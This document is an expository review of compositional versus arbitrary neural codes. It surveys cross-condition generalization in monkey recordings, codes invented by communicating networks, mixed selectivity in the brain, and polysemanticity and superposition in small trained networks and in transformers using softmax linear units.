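1. Hold out four objects that have four different colours and four different shapes, so that every colour and every shape still appears among the other twelve.
2. Use the twelve objects to fit a simple rule, such as one vector for each colour and one for each shape, which add up to an object's code.
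3. Predict the active sets of the four held-out objects.
4. Repeat with other held-out objects, and run the whole procedure on shuffled codes to see how well it does by chance.

With the compositional code, the rule predicts all four active sets. With an arbitrary code, the twelve known objects leave four pairs of units, which can be assigned to the remaining four objects in 24 ways. A random assignment gets one of the four right on average, so chance accuracy is 25%.

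The test can also run in the opposite direction, from activity to attributes. Neuroscientists call this version cross-condition generalization. To test for colour, we could train a linear decoder to distinguish the green circle from the yellow circle and then apply it to squares, triangles and stars. In the compositional code, the decoder gives unit 3 (green) a weight of 1 and unit 4 (yellow) a weight of −1, and it works for every shape. In the arbitrary code, it gives a weight of 1 to units 2 and 8, which the green circle activates, and −1 to units 3 and 6, which the yellow circle activates. It then classifies the green square and the green star as yellow and gives a total of 0 for the other four objects, so it gets none of the six right.

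An ordinary decoding test trains a decoder on some responses to every combination and evaluates it on other responses to the same combinations. A local code with one neuron per object would pass such a test perfectly but would fail cross-condition generalization, because training on circles provides no information about the neurons for squares.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used the test on 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, 629 in the hippocampus and 749 in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either hold or release a button. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards for all four images changed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of two contexts. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups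 of four in 35 ways. Bernardi and colleagues tested all 35. For each split, they trained a decoder on some conditions from both groups, tested it on the rest, and averaged over all ways of choosing the training conditions. Their baseline placed the conditions at random points in the space of neural activity, which is the counterpart of shuffling whole items.

Before the next image appeared, ordinary decoders could decode most of the 35 groupings, but few groupings generalized across conditions. The context and the previous trial's reward generalized in all three areas. The monkey's previous action generalized in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could decode it there. The contrast was clearest just after the image appeared, when ordinary decoding of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 90% accurate but cross-condition generalization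 was at chance. The difference between the two measures may also matter for behaviour. Before the image appeared, generalization for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower on trials where the monkey then made a mistake, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial network they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. An ordinary decoder could read all 35 groupings of the digits almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two groupings the network had learned to report generalized significantly.

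A result below chance can also be informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder that learned to tell from neural activity whether a player was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the player was chasing, but 0.32 for the prey the player had not chosen, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The activity still represented whether the unchosen prey was on the left or right, but in the opposite direction.

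### When the population passes and single units fail

Passing the held-out combination test does not show that individual units have meanings. Bernardi and colleagues point out that rotating a code does not change its cross-condition generalization if the decoder is linear, because the decoder's weights can rotate too. After the rotation, every neuron may respond to a mixture of variables. Few of the neurons they recorded responded to only one variable, even in areas where several variables generalized well.

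Scores that examine one symbol at a time have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rules that combine symbols. Korbak and colleagues ran seven measures on nine codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes. In the rotated code, each colour and each shape has a number, and one symbol gives the difference between the two numbers while the other gives their sum. Anyone who knows this rule can work out both attributes, including for new combinations, yet neither symbol is about colour or shape alone. Tree reconstruction error with a linear composition function was the only measure on which the rotated code and the five other codes with complex rules scored well. A receiver network interpreted new combinations poorly in five of these six codes, including the rotated one, perhaps because the network was too limited to learn the rule. A failed held-out test therefore shows only that a particular kind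 of predictor did not find a rule.

If a layer passes the held-out combination test and its units also have high bag-of-symbols scores, interpreting individual units is realistic. If it passes only the held-out test, its components probably correspond to directions, as in a spread-feature code. If it fails both, it may have a whole-item code, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong attributes or too simple a predictor.

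Real layers can also fall between compositional and arbitrary. A perfectly compositional geometry limits which groups of items a linear decoder can separate, as with the threshold neurons in the sixteen-object example. In the monkeys' brains, decoding accuracy averaged over the 35 groupings was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image and about 0.88 after it. Both are higher than a perfectly compositional geometry with the same amount of generalization would allow. The recorded activity had a shared direction for context in some periods, plus variation specific to particular combinations.

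### Codes that communicating networks invent

A receiver cannot use whole-item codes to decode combinations it has never seen, so we might expect networks that handle new combinations to use compositional codes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with inputs that had two to four attributes and 4 to 100 values per attribute. They held out 10% of the combinations and usually trained ten pairs of networks in each setting. When there were enough possible inputs, the networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. Accuracy also depended on the proportion of combinations in the training data. With 10,000 inputs sampled from two attributes, accuracy on new combinations was 92.7% with 100 values per attribute but only 22.8% with 200, where the sample covered a quarter of the combinations.

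The codes that generalized best were not the most compositional. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with any of the three scores (topographic similarity and the two kinds of disentanglement) in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as expected by chance. One code had a positional disentanglement of only 0.05, yet the receiver identified over 99% of new combinations. Each of its three symbols carried similar amounts of information about both attributes, and shuffling any one symbol across messages reduced accuracy on each attribute to 31% or less. In a code with a positional disentanglement of 0.70, shuffling the second symbol reduced accuracy on one attribute to 3% and left the other at 100%.

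A purely arbitrary whole-item code could not succeed on new combinations, so the low-scoring code must have followed some rule that involved several symbols at once. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) similarly uses hand-designed codes to argue that a code can support generalization without "naïve compositionality", which requires each symbol to have a meaning that does not depend on the others.

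Chaabouni and colleagues did find that compositional codes have advantages. Among all codes with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5. Compositional codes were also easier to pass on to new receivers, which the researchers tested by freezing some senders and training receivers from scratch. In one setting, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how fast receivers of the original type learned the code, and at 0.80 with how well they then handled new combinations.

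Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about two objects at a time and held out a third of the possible pairs of objects. Networks whose codes had lower tree reconstruction error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new pairs (r = 0.50), but they also tended to perform worse overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many codes had a low error because the sender used a trivial strategy, such as always sending the same message. Andreas also found pairs of networks that generalized about equally well despite very different errors, such as two whose codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 and which earned rewards of 0.61 and 0.59 on new objects.

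Compositional codes have a clearer advantage in more recent work. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, trained networks to communicate about the elasticity and friction of balls in simulated videos. Each property had five values, and five of the 25 combinations were held out for testing, with each value of each property appearing once. Training replaced the receivers with new ones every 40 epochs (passes through the training data), which favours codes that are easy to learn. Of 80 runs with two communicating agents, 43 (54%) produced codes that Kaszyński classified as compositional. Accuracy on the held-out combinations was 79.3% in these runs and 75.9% in the others. With four agents that each saw only part of the video, all 80 runs produced compositional codes, and accuracy on the held-out combinations was 98.3%. A single sender with the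 same total message capacity did not show this effect, so the separation between agents seems to have made the code more compositional.

Kaszyński's positional scores are not comparable with those of Chaabouni and colleagues because his formula divides by the largest mutual information instead of by the entropy. A symbol that carries very little information can therefore get the maximum score if that information concerns only one attribute. The arbitrary sixteen-object code would score 0.63 on this formula, above his threshold of 0.4 for compositional codes. This probably does not explain his main result, because the symbols in his compositional runs each carried a lot of information about one attribute. In addition, setting one symbol to zero reduced accuracy by about 15% on its own attribute and by less than 3% on the other.

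### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about neurons with mixed selectivity, which encode a combination of variables (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*). These neurons could belong to a few types that each combine particular variables, or each neuron could have its own random mixture.

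Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed a test of whether neurons fall into types. They recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of rats that judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both and chose between two ports. They represented each neuron's responses as a vector and measured the angles between each vector and its nearest neighbours. If the neurons fell into types, these angles would be smaller than those between random vectors and their nearest neighbours. The measured angles were consistent with random vectors. Few neurons responded only to the choice or only to the kind of stimulus, but a linear decoder could easily read both from the population.

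Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, reached the opposite conclusion for the rat orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. They adapted the test so that the random vectors had the same overall correlations as the data, because these correlations can make neurons look similar even when there are no distinct types. The recorded neurons still formed distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable, such as confidence, in a model of the rats' decisions.

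The same brain area gave a different result in monkeys. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded 68 units in one monkey and 342 in another (here a "unit" is the signal from one neuron or a few neighbouring ones). The monkeys saw offers of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice and accepted an offer by keeping their gaze still for several seconds. For each unit, the researchers estimated coefficients for how strongly it represented the offer size, the choice and the expected reward. The distribution of these coefficients did not differ significantly from a bell curve, which is consistent with random assignment of variables to units. If units specialised, most coefficients would be near zero and a few would be large. Units also represented two or more variables about as often as independent assignment would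 predict. The variables could still be separated using weighted sums over the population, so this resembles a spread-feature code.

The studies used different species, tasks and statistics, so they don't directly contradict each other. A test on three coefficients could also miss groups that appear in comparisons of responses across many conditions. Failing to find a difference from random assignment is weaker evidence with 68 units than with several hundred. Another study of rats, *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, found that only a small fraction of units represented both an old rule and a new one.

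Learning can change how neurons mix variables. Federman, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex*, trained mice to lick for water after one of four combinations of two odours and two visual settings. They recorded 177 neurons from six mice in their first session and 117 neurons from four mice that had mastered the task. In the first session, 47.8% of the neurons they could model were in clusters dominated by a single variable. In the expert mice, neurons responded to more variables, and 30.6% were in clusters that combined odour with variables such as setting, reward and licking. The researchers conclude that the mixing has structure, but clustering divides any data into groups, so a comparison with randomly mixed neurons, as in Raposo's test, would be stronger evidence. Additional variables could also have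 been easier to detect after learning, because the model explained 66% of the variation in averaged responses in expert mice and only 24% in the first session.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares monkey neurons' responses to two contexts across two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, a neuron's preference for a context in one set did not predict its preference in the other (r = −0.15, not significant). After learning, it did (r = 0.37), and a decoder for context trained on one set also worked on the other. This is a move towards compositional reuse, since the same neurons now represented context in both sets.

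Random and structured mixing can also occur together. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, information about the side of the body and the type of movement (imagined or attempted) was randomly distributed.

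### Sparse activity and near-random wiring in the fly

The fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain area for learning about odours, is similar to a top-k layer with random input weights. About 50 types of smell channel feed roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each Kenyon cell samples only a handful of channels. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination*, showed that inhibition keeps Kenyon cell activity sparse. The cells excite a large inhibitory neuron, which then suppresses them. When the researchers blocked this feedback, more cells responded to each odour and flies had more trouble learning to distinguish similar odours.

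*Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Caron, Ruta and colleagues, 2013) traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. The combinations of channels looked random, with no sign that channels with similar odour responses, positions or developmental origins tended to share Kenyon cells. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) mapped these connections with electron microscopy and found that channels that mostly respond to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, partly because their fibres end near each other.

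Even random wiring would not produce a random whole-item code, because two similar odours activate many of the same channels and therefore tend to activate overlapping sets of Kenyon cells. The code could have high topographic similarity even though each cell responds to an arbitrary mixture of channels. This is another reason a high score for the whole population doesn't mean that single units are interpretable.

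### The tests depend on the chosen attributes

The result of every test in this section depends on the list of attributes it uses. If the attributes were "toves" and "raths", for example, the arbitrary sixteen-object code would score 1 on all the measures. Vaccari and colleagues raise two practical versions of this problem. A neuron may seem to respond to only one variable because the experiment did not vary the others that affect it. And whether a neuron counts as mixed can depend on how researchers divide up the variables. They might call a neuron selective if it responds to position, which has a horizontal and a vertical part, but mixed if it responds to an equally complex combination of position and context.

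Researchers can rely less on a list of attributes by testing every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups, as Bernardi and colleagues did with their 35. This quickly becomes impractical, because there are 6,435 such divisions for 16 conditions and about 300 million for 32. The results also need interpretation. Testing every division of the arbitrary sixteen-object code would show that the objects in the first two rows form a group that generalizes perfectly, but the researcher would still have to work out whether those eight objects have anything in common.

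## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Researchers who make the training data themselves know every feature in it, so they don't have to choose the right attributes. They can train a small network on this data and count how many features each neuron represents. In most of these experiments, features share neurons, even in some layers with more neurons than features, but under certain conditions each neuron represents only one feature.

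### Rare features share neurons

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to reproduce ten input features through a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. They weighted errors on each feature 25% less than errors on the one before. They also varied how often the features were present. For each frequency, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error, so their results describe the best solutions that training found.

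When each feature was present at least half the time, each of the five neurons represented a single feature, and the other five of the ten features were not represented. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important ones each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. At 15%, only two neurons still represented a single feature, and at 8% none did. At 4% or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, which is possible because five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

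The code for three features in two neurons is small enough to write out. Call the features A, B and C, and suppose each is either 0 or 1. A has a weight of 1 to both neurons, B has weights of 1 and −1, and C has weights of −1 and 1. The output layer uses the same weights, with a bias of −1 for A. (These round numbers simplify the trained weights.)

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
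|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | B |
| C | 0 | 1 | C |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | A |

Neuron 1 is active for both A and B, and only neuron 2 shows which of them is present. The code fails when B and C occur together, because they cancel out. If B and C occur independently, this happens on a quarter of inputs when each is present half the time, but on only one input in 400 when each is present 5% of the time. In the second case, representing the extra feature is worth the occasional error.

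Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this task. A network doesn't need ReLU to copy its input, and training will bypass the ReLU where possible. They therefore also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, and 40 neurons could serve only 20 features without sharing. Each neuron still represented one feature when features were present 30% of the time, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. In between, a network could contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it was monosemantic.

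### Computing one "and" on several neurons

These networks mostly handle each feature separately. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, examines networks that have to combine features. The researchers call the method they found "feature channel coding".

In the simplest version, a layer has to compute "x₃ and x₆", where each variable is 0 or 1. A single neuron can do this with weights of 1 from both variables and a bias of −1, because ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) is 1 only if both are 1. Feature channel coding repeats this calculation on every neuron in a chosen set, such as neurons 4 and 10. That set is the code for "x₃ and x₆". Another "and" uses a different set, and the sets may overlap.

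Suppose the codes for "x₂ and x₄" and "x₇ and x₉" both include neuron 2, which makes it polysemantic. If x₂ and x₇ are true, neuron 2 receives 2 − 1 = 1 and fires although neither "and" is true. The other neurons in the two codes receive at most 1 − 1 = 0 and don't fire, so the next layer can avoid the error by responding only when most of a code is active. A single shared neuron has less effect when the codes are larger.

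To see whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 input variables, 16 hidden neurons and one output neuron. They divided the variables into eight random pairs, each forming an "and" clause that is true when both its variables are true. The network had to output "true" if at least one clause was true. They trained it on 30,000 inputs with two to six true variables each.

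The first-layer weights look disordered at first. To find the codes, the researchers placed the columns for paired variables side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In every remaining row, the two columns of a pair were nearly identical. The code for a clause is the set of these neurons with positive weights from both of its variables:

| Clause | Neurons in its code |
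|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

One can read these codes from the signs of the weights, without recording activations. The neurons also had negative biases, as the calculation requires, though the biases and weights were not round numbers.

Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses. It responds about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which are in different clauses, as to x₃ and x₁₁, which make the formula true. Other neurons distinguish the two pairs. The pair x₃ and x₁₁ activates six neurons that count towards "true", while x₃ and x₄ overlap in only two. Neurons with negative output weights also separate the pairs. For example, neuron 3 has positive weights from x₃ and x₄, so it counts against "true" when both are present, but its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel.

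The researchers could also recover the formula without knowing the pairs. They matched each variable with the one whose column of absolute first-layer weights was most similar to its own. When the network had enough training data to perform well, this method almost always found every pair.

This is a spread-feature code, in which each feature is one "and". The network had enough neurons to give every clause its own, but training settled on codes in which clauses share neurons. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because there are far more shared codes, an explanation they say still needs a proof or further experiments. If no neuron serves two clauses, each of the 16 neurons can join one of the eight clauses or none, which gives at most 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. If each neuron can serve any set of the eight clauses, there are 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, though many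 of those wouldn't compute the formula.

The same kind of code appeared in a second task, which is closer to vision. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to report whether a string of zeros and ones contained four ones in a row. For each of the 125 places where such a run could start, an average of 12.8 neurons had positive weights at all four positions of the run. Only 70 neurons took part in these codes, so each helped encode about 23 starting places on average. Using only these codes, the researchers identified exactly the right set of starting places on 83% of test inputs, although they had trained the network only to answer yes or no.

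### When the codes no longer fit

Adler and colleagues also increased the number of clauses until the networks failed. These formulas had 32 variables and clauses of four variables each, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In all three cases, errors began to accumulate when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

A count of the available weights explains why. About half of the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of their input weights were positive. (If all the input weights were positive, the network couldn't distinguish four true variables in one clause from four in different clauses.) With m neurons and v variables, this leaves about mv/4 positive weights for codes. A neuron needs four of them to take part in a clause's code, so with c clauses, the average code can have about

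mv / (16c)

neurons. For 32 variables this is 2m/c, which falls to 2 when c equals m. The trained networks reached this limit almost exactly, and errors appeared once the average code had fewer than about two neurons. The researchers saw no sign of an alternative method that took over when the codes ran out of room.

Theory allows far more than one feature per neuron. An earlier proof gives an upper limit of order n²/log n on the number of two-variable "ands" that n neurons can compute. The limit on the trained networks comes from this particular task and type of code. Adler and colleagues report that networks trained on two-variable clauses could handle many more clauses.

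### Codes with interchangeable neurons

If a code is arbitrary, another code with the same general properties should work about as well. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on a network that had to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. Each feature was present 2% of the time. After training, each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features.

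The researchers took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The output layer then indicated the second feature in every case. The set of active neurons therefore determines the feature, and their exact values matter little.

A simplified version of the network used only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times the original with the trained network's own codes, and 1.12 times with artificial codes designed to be of equal length and overlap little. With random codes that lacked this adjustment, the loss was 1.90 times the original. Performance depended on codes being easy to tell apart, but hardly on which feature had which code.

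Whether the network shared neurons depended on how training penalized errors. With the usual squared error, it computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, it spread its errors over all 100 features by sharing neurons. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had this effect.

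### Sharing by accident

*Incidental polysemanticity* describes another way that features can come to share neurons even when there are enough for each to have its own. It studies a network that reproduces one feature at a time. Training penalizes the total size of the hidden activations, which pushes each feature to use few neurons.

Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down equally. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until the feature has weight on only one neuron, usually the one with the largest weight at the start. With m neurons, two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m.

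What happens next depends on the signs. If both weights are positive or both negative, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs differ, the false output is negative, the final ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing pushes the features apart. This happens half the time. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

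n² / (4m).

Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula. The formula gives 64 shared neurons for the smallest layer and 4 for the largest, which has 16 neurons per feature. A layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to have fewer than one shared neuron.

The result depends on the features never appearing together. One reader predicted that if they sometimes did, sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, because two features with opposite signs on one neuron would cancel out, like B and C in the small code above. The researchers agreed that this assumption matters but argued that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice. The sign mechanism also can't occur in a layer that applies ReLU before the top-k rule, because its activations are never negative. The researchers suggest that such a layer could still share neurons by accident if later layers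 can use the context to tell the features apart, but they didn't test this.

### Neurons that serve one cluster

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, obtained the opposite result with clustered data. In their main experiment, each input had 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identified the cluster, since number c was close to 1 in cluster c and close to 0 in the others. The network had to predict a value that depended on one of the next 25 numbers, and the cluster determined which one. In cluster 3, for example, the value depended only on number 28. The last ten numbers were irrelevant. The network had 4,096 hidden neurons and received no cluster labels.

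The researchers measured two properties of each neuron. The specialization score asks how much of the neuron's weight vector w lies in the two directions that matter for a single cluster, μ_c (which identifies the cluster) and v_c (which determines the value):

S = max over c of √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / ‖w‖.

They called a neuron specialized if S was at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score asks whether a specialized neuron's activity is also confined to its cluster. If h is the neuron's activation, then

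M = (average h² in its own cluster) / (sum of the average h² in every cluster).

A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04, and one that responded only to its own would score 1.

The experiments compared the activation functions ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies one weighted sum by a gate computed from another. ReGLU uses ReLU for the gate, and SwiGLU uses a smooth function. The percentages below refer to neurons that contributed noticeably to the output.

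| | ReLU | GELU | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing neurons | 3,879 | 431 | 406 | 249 |
| Specialized | 15.7% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| Mean M of specialized neurons | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Specialized neurons with M above 1/2 | 65.7% | 45.7% | 95.6% | 71.8% |

Random weights produced no specialized neurons. In the trained networks, only a minority of the contributing neurons were both specialized and mostly active in one cluster. Multiplying the percentages gives about 10% for ReLU, 36% for GELU, 42% for ReGLU and 41% for SwiGLU. The ReLU figure is low partly because that network used so many neurons. It had about 600 specialized neurons, more than any of the others.

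With 50 clusters whose directions could overlap, the combined figures were about 22%, 49%, 75% and 27%. When the value depended on three directions in each cluster, 95% of the contributing ReGLU neurons were specialized, and all of these had M above 1/2.

Specialization also helped the networks learn from less data. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared them with an adaptive method that learns a single set of important directions for the whole dataset. The two performed similarly with one or two clusters, but the networks did better as the number of clusters grew.

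### Local or compositional?

A neuron that responds only to cluster 3 is monosemantic, since all the inputs that activate it share a property. But each input belongs to only one cluster, and no two clusters share a component that the prediction depends on. The neuron is therefore more like a unit in Thorpe's local code, which has a separate neuron for each coloured shape, than like a unit for "red". The experiment shows that training can give unrelated cases separate neurons, but not that it reuses a neuron wherever the same component occurs.

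An experiment could test that by making the 25 clusters combinations of five colours and five shapes, with some of the predictions depending only on colour. The monosemanticity score would then be misleading, because a neuron that responded equally to all five clusters of red objects would score only 0.2.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, trained networks on images with a single bright pixel. The networks had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden layer used ReLU, and training penalized large activations and weights. When all combinations of region and position were equally common, each neuron represented either the region or the position. Neurons that represented the region were therefore reused across positions, which is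 compositional reuse.

The neurons became mixed when the researchers removed combinations of extreme values from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid. Removing the diagonal, a more drastic change, did not have this effect. Adding correlations while keeping the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners.

Their theory explains why the corners matter in a simpler network whose activations must stay at or above zero and use as little energy as possible. Suppose two variables range from −1 to 1. A neuron for either variable alone needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. A mixed neuron, which adds the two variables, needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 at once. Energy grows with the square of the bias, so the mixed neuron uses 4 units of energy, while two separate neurons use 2 in total. If the corner where both are −1 is missing and the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs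 a bias of only 1 and uses less energy than the separate ones. In one experiment, removing a single data point turned separate neurons into mixed ones.

### What decides whether neurons are shared

Features that never appear together can share a neuron without increasing the loss, as in *Incidental polysemanticity*. Features that usually appear together can also end up on one unit, because the pair then needs only one unit instead of two. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network too little room for pairs of features that always occurred together, it sometimes represented only their sum. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that in sparse autoencoders, the cause is how often two features occur together, not how strongly they are correlated. Two independent features that are each present on 90% of inputs have no correlation, yet they occur together on 81% of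 inputs. A top-k layer could also combine frequent pairs, since using one unit for a pair allows another unit to be active. Separate units are most useful when two features often appear together but also often appear apart.

A wider layer reduces the need for features to share neurons, but how much it helps depends on how training assigns them. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, each feature ends up on one neuron, and the number of neurons needed to keep any two features from sharing one grows with the square of the number of features. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of their task, each neuron instead aligns with one cluster early in training, so clusters don't compete for a neuron, but some cluster may get none. With K clusters, K · log(K/η) neurons are enough to cover all of them with probability at least 1 − η. For 256 clusters and a 1% risk of missing one, that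 is about 2,600 neurons. The theorem covers only the direction of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a neuron is inactive for other clusters.

The activation function affects whether a neuron stays silent outside its cluster. In the cluster experiments, number 28 varies as much in other clusters as in cluster 3, so a neuron with a large weight on it will respond in every cluster unless a threshold or gate keeps it off when there is no evidence of cluster 3. ReLU can set a neuron to exactly zero, while GELU and the smooth gate in SwiGLU let small values through. This is consistent with ReLU scoring higher than GELU on monosemanticity, and ReGLU higher than SwiGLU. But the networks also differed in how many neurons they used, so the activation function may not be the only reason.

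Similar networks can learn different codes depending on how they are initialized. In the cluster theorem, a neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster it will serve. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting with negative biases led to more monosemantic neurons. The network's loss and monosemanticity were comparable to those of the best network trained with a penalty on activations, so at least in this case monosemantic neurons did not reduce performance. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training. This might separate the two features, but the researchers did not test it.

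*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) found that features of similar importance were more likely to share neurons. This fits the results from the absolute-value networks, in which the most important features had their own neurons.

### What known features make possible, and what is missing

When researchers know the features, they can test an explanation by replacing a trained code with a designed one, or by comparing a recovered formula with the true one. They can also discover that an apparent result has a different cause. An earlier version of the network with 50 neurons and 100 features had a lower loss than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be sharing neurons to compute more than 50. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the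 design accidentally mixed other inputs into the target outputs. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of the correct outputs for each feature.

These tasks leave out much of what makes real networks difficult. In most of them, every feature is a separate input number from the start, whereas a language model has to construct features such as "past tense" over many layers. The researchers also choose the number of features and how often they occur together. Apart from the task in which a network reported regions and positions, few of the tasks reward a neuron for responding to the same component in different combinations, so they offer more opportunities for arbitrary than compositional reuse.

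None of these networks used the top-k rule either. ReLU, biases or penalties made their neurons sparse and let the number of active neurons vary from input to input. Under a top-k rule, a neuron that responds to an unrelated feature can also push another neuron out of the active set. These experiments do not measure this additional drawback of sharing.

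## Experiments that train language models with competing neurons

Some researchers have trained transformer language models in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, where the competition usually takes place. The resulting neurons are much easier to describe than ordinary ones, but there is less evidence that they are reused compositionally.

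### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced competition by changing the activation function to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax gives each neuron a share proportional to the exponential of its input, and the shares add up to 1. Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share.

| Inputs to four neurons | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | about 2, 0, 2, 0 |
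| 4, 0, 0, 0 | about 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The last two input vectors have the same length, but the one on a single neuron keeps almost all of it, while the one spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its length. This should discourage codes that spread a feature over several neurons.

With this change alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Their models then performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

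Some of the researchers read about 20 text snippets that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, adding competition and an extra LayerNorm raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary models and those with competing neurons, so competition accounts for only part of the improvement.

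The LayerNorm also undoes some of the competition. Because it ignores the overall scale of the activations, the next layer receives the same values as if softmax had never divided by its total:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

A feature spread over many neurons can pass through as small activations, which the LayerNorm enlarges when no neuron is strongly active. One researcher checked this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely than before it to be unrelated to the two words. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the finding that performance recovered once spread-out features could pass through.

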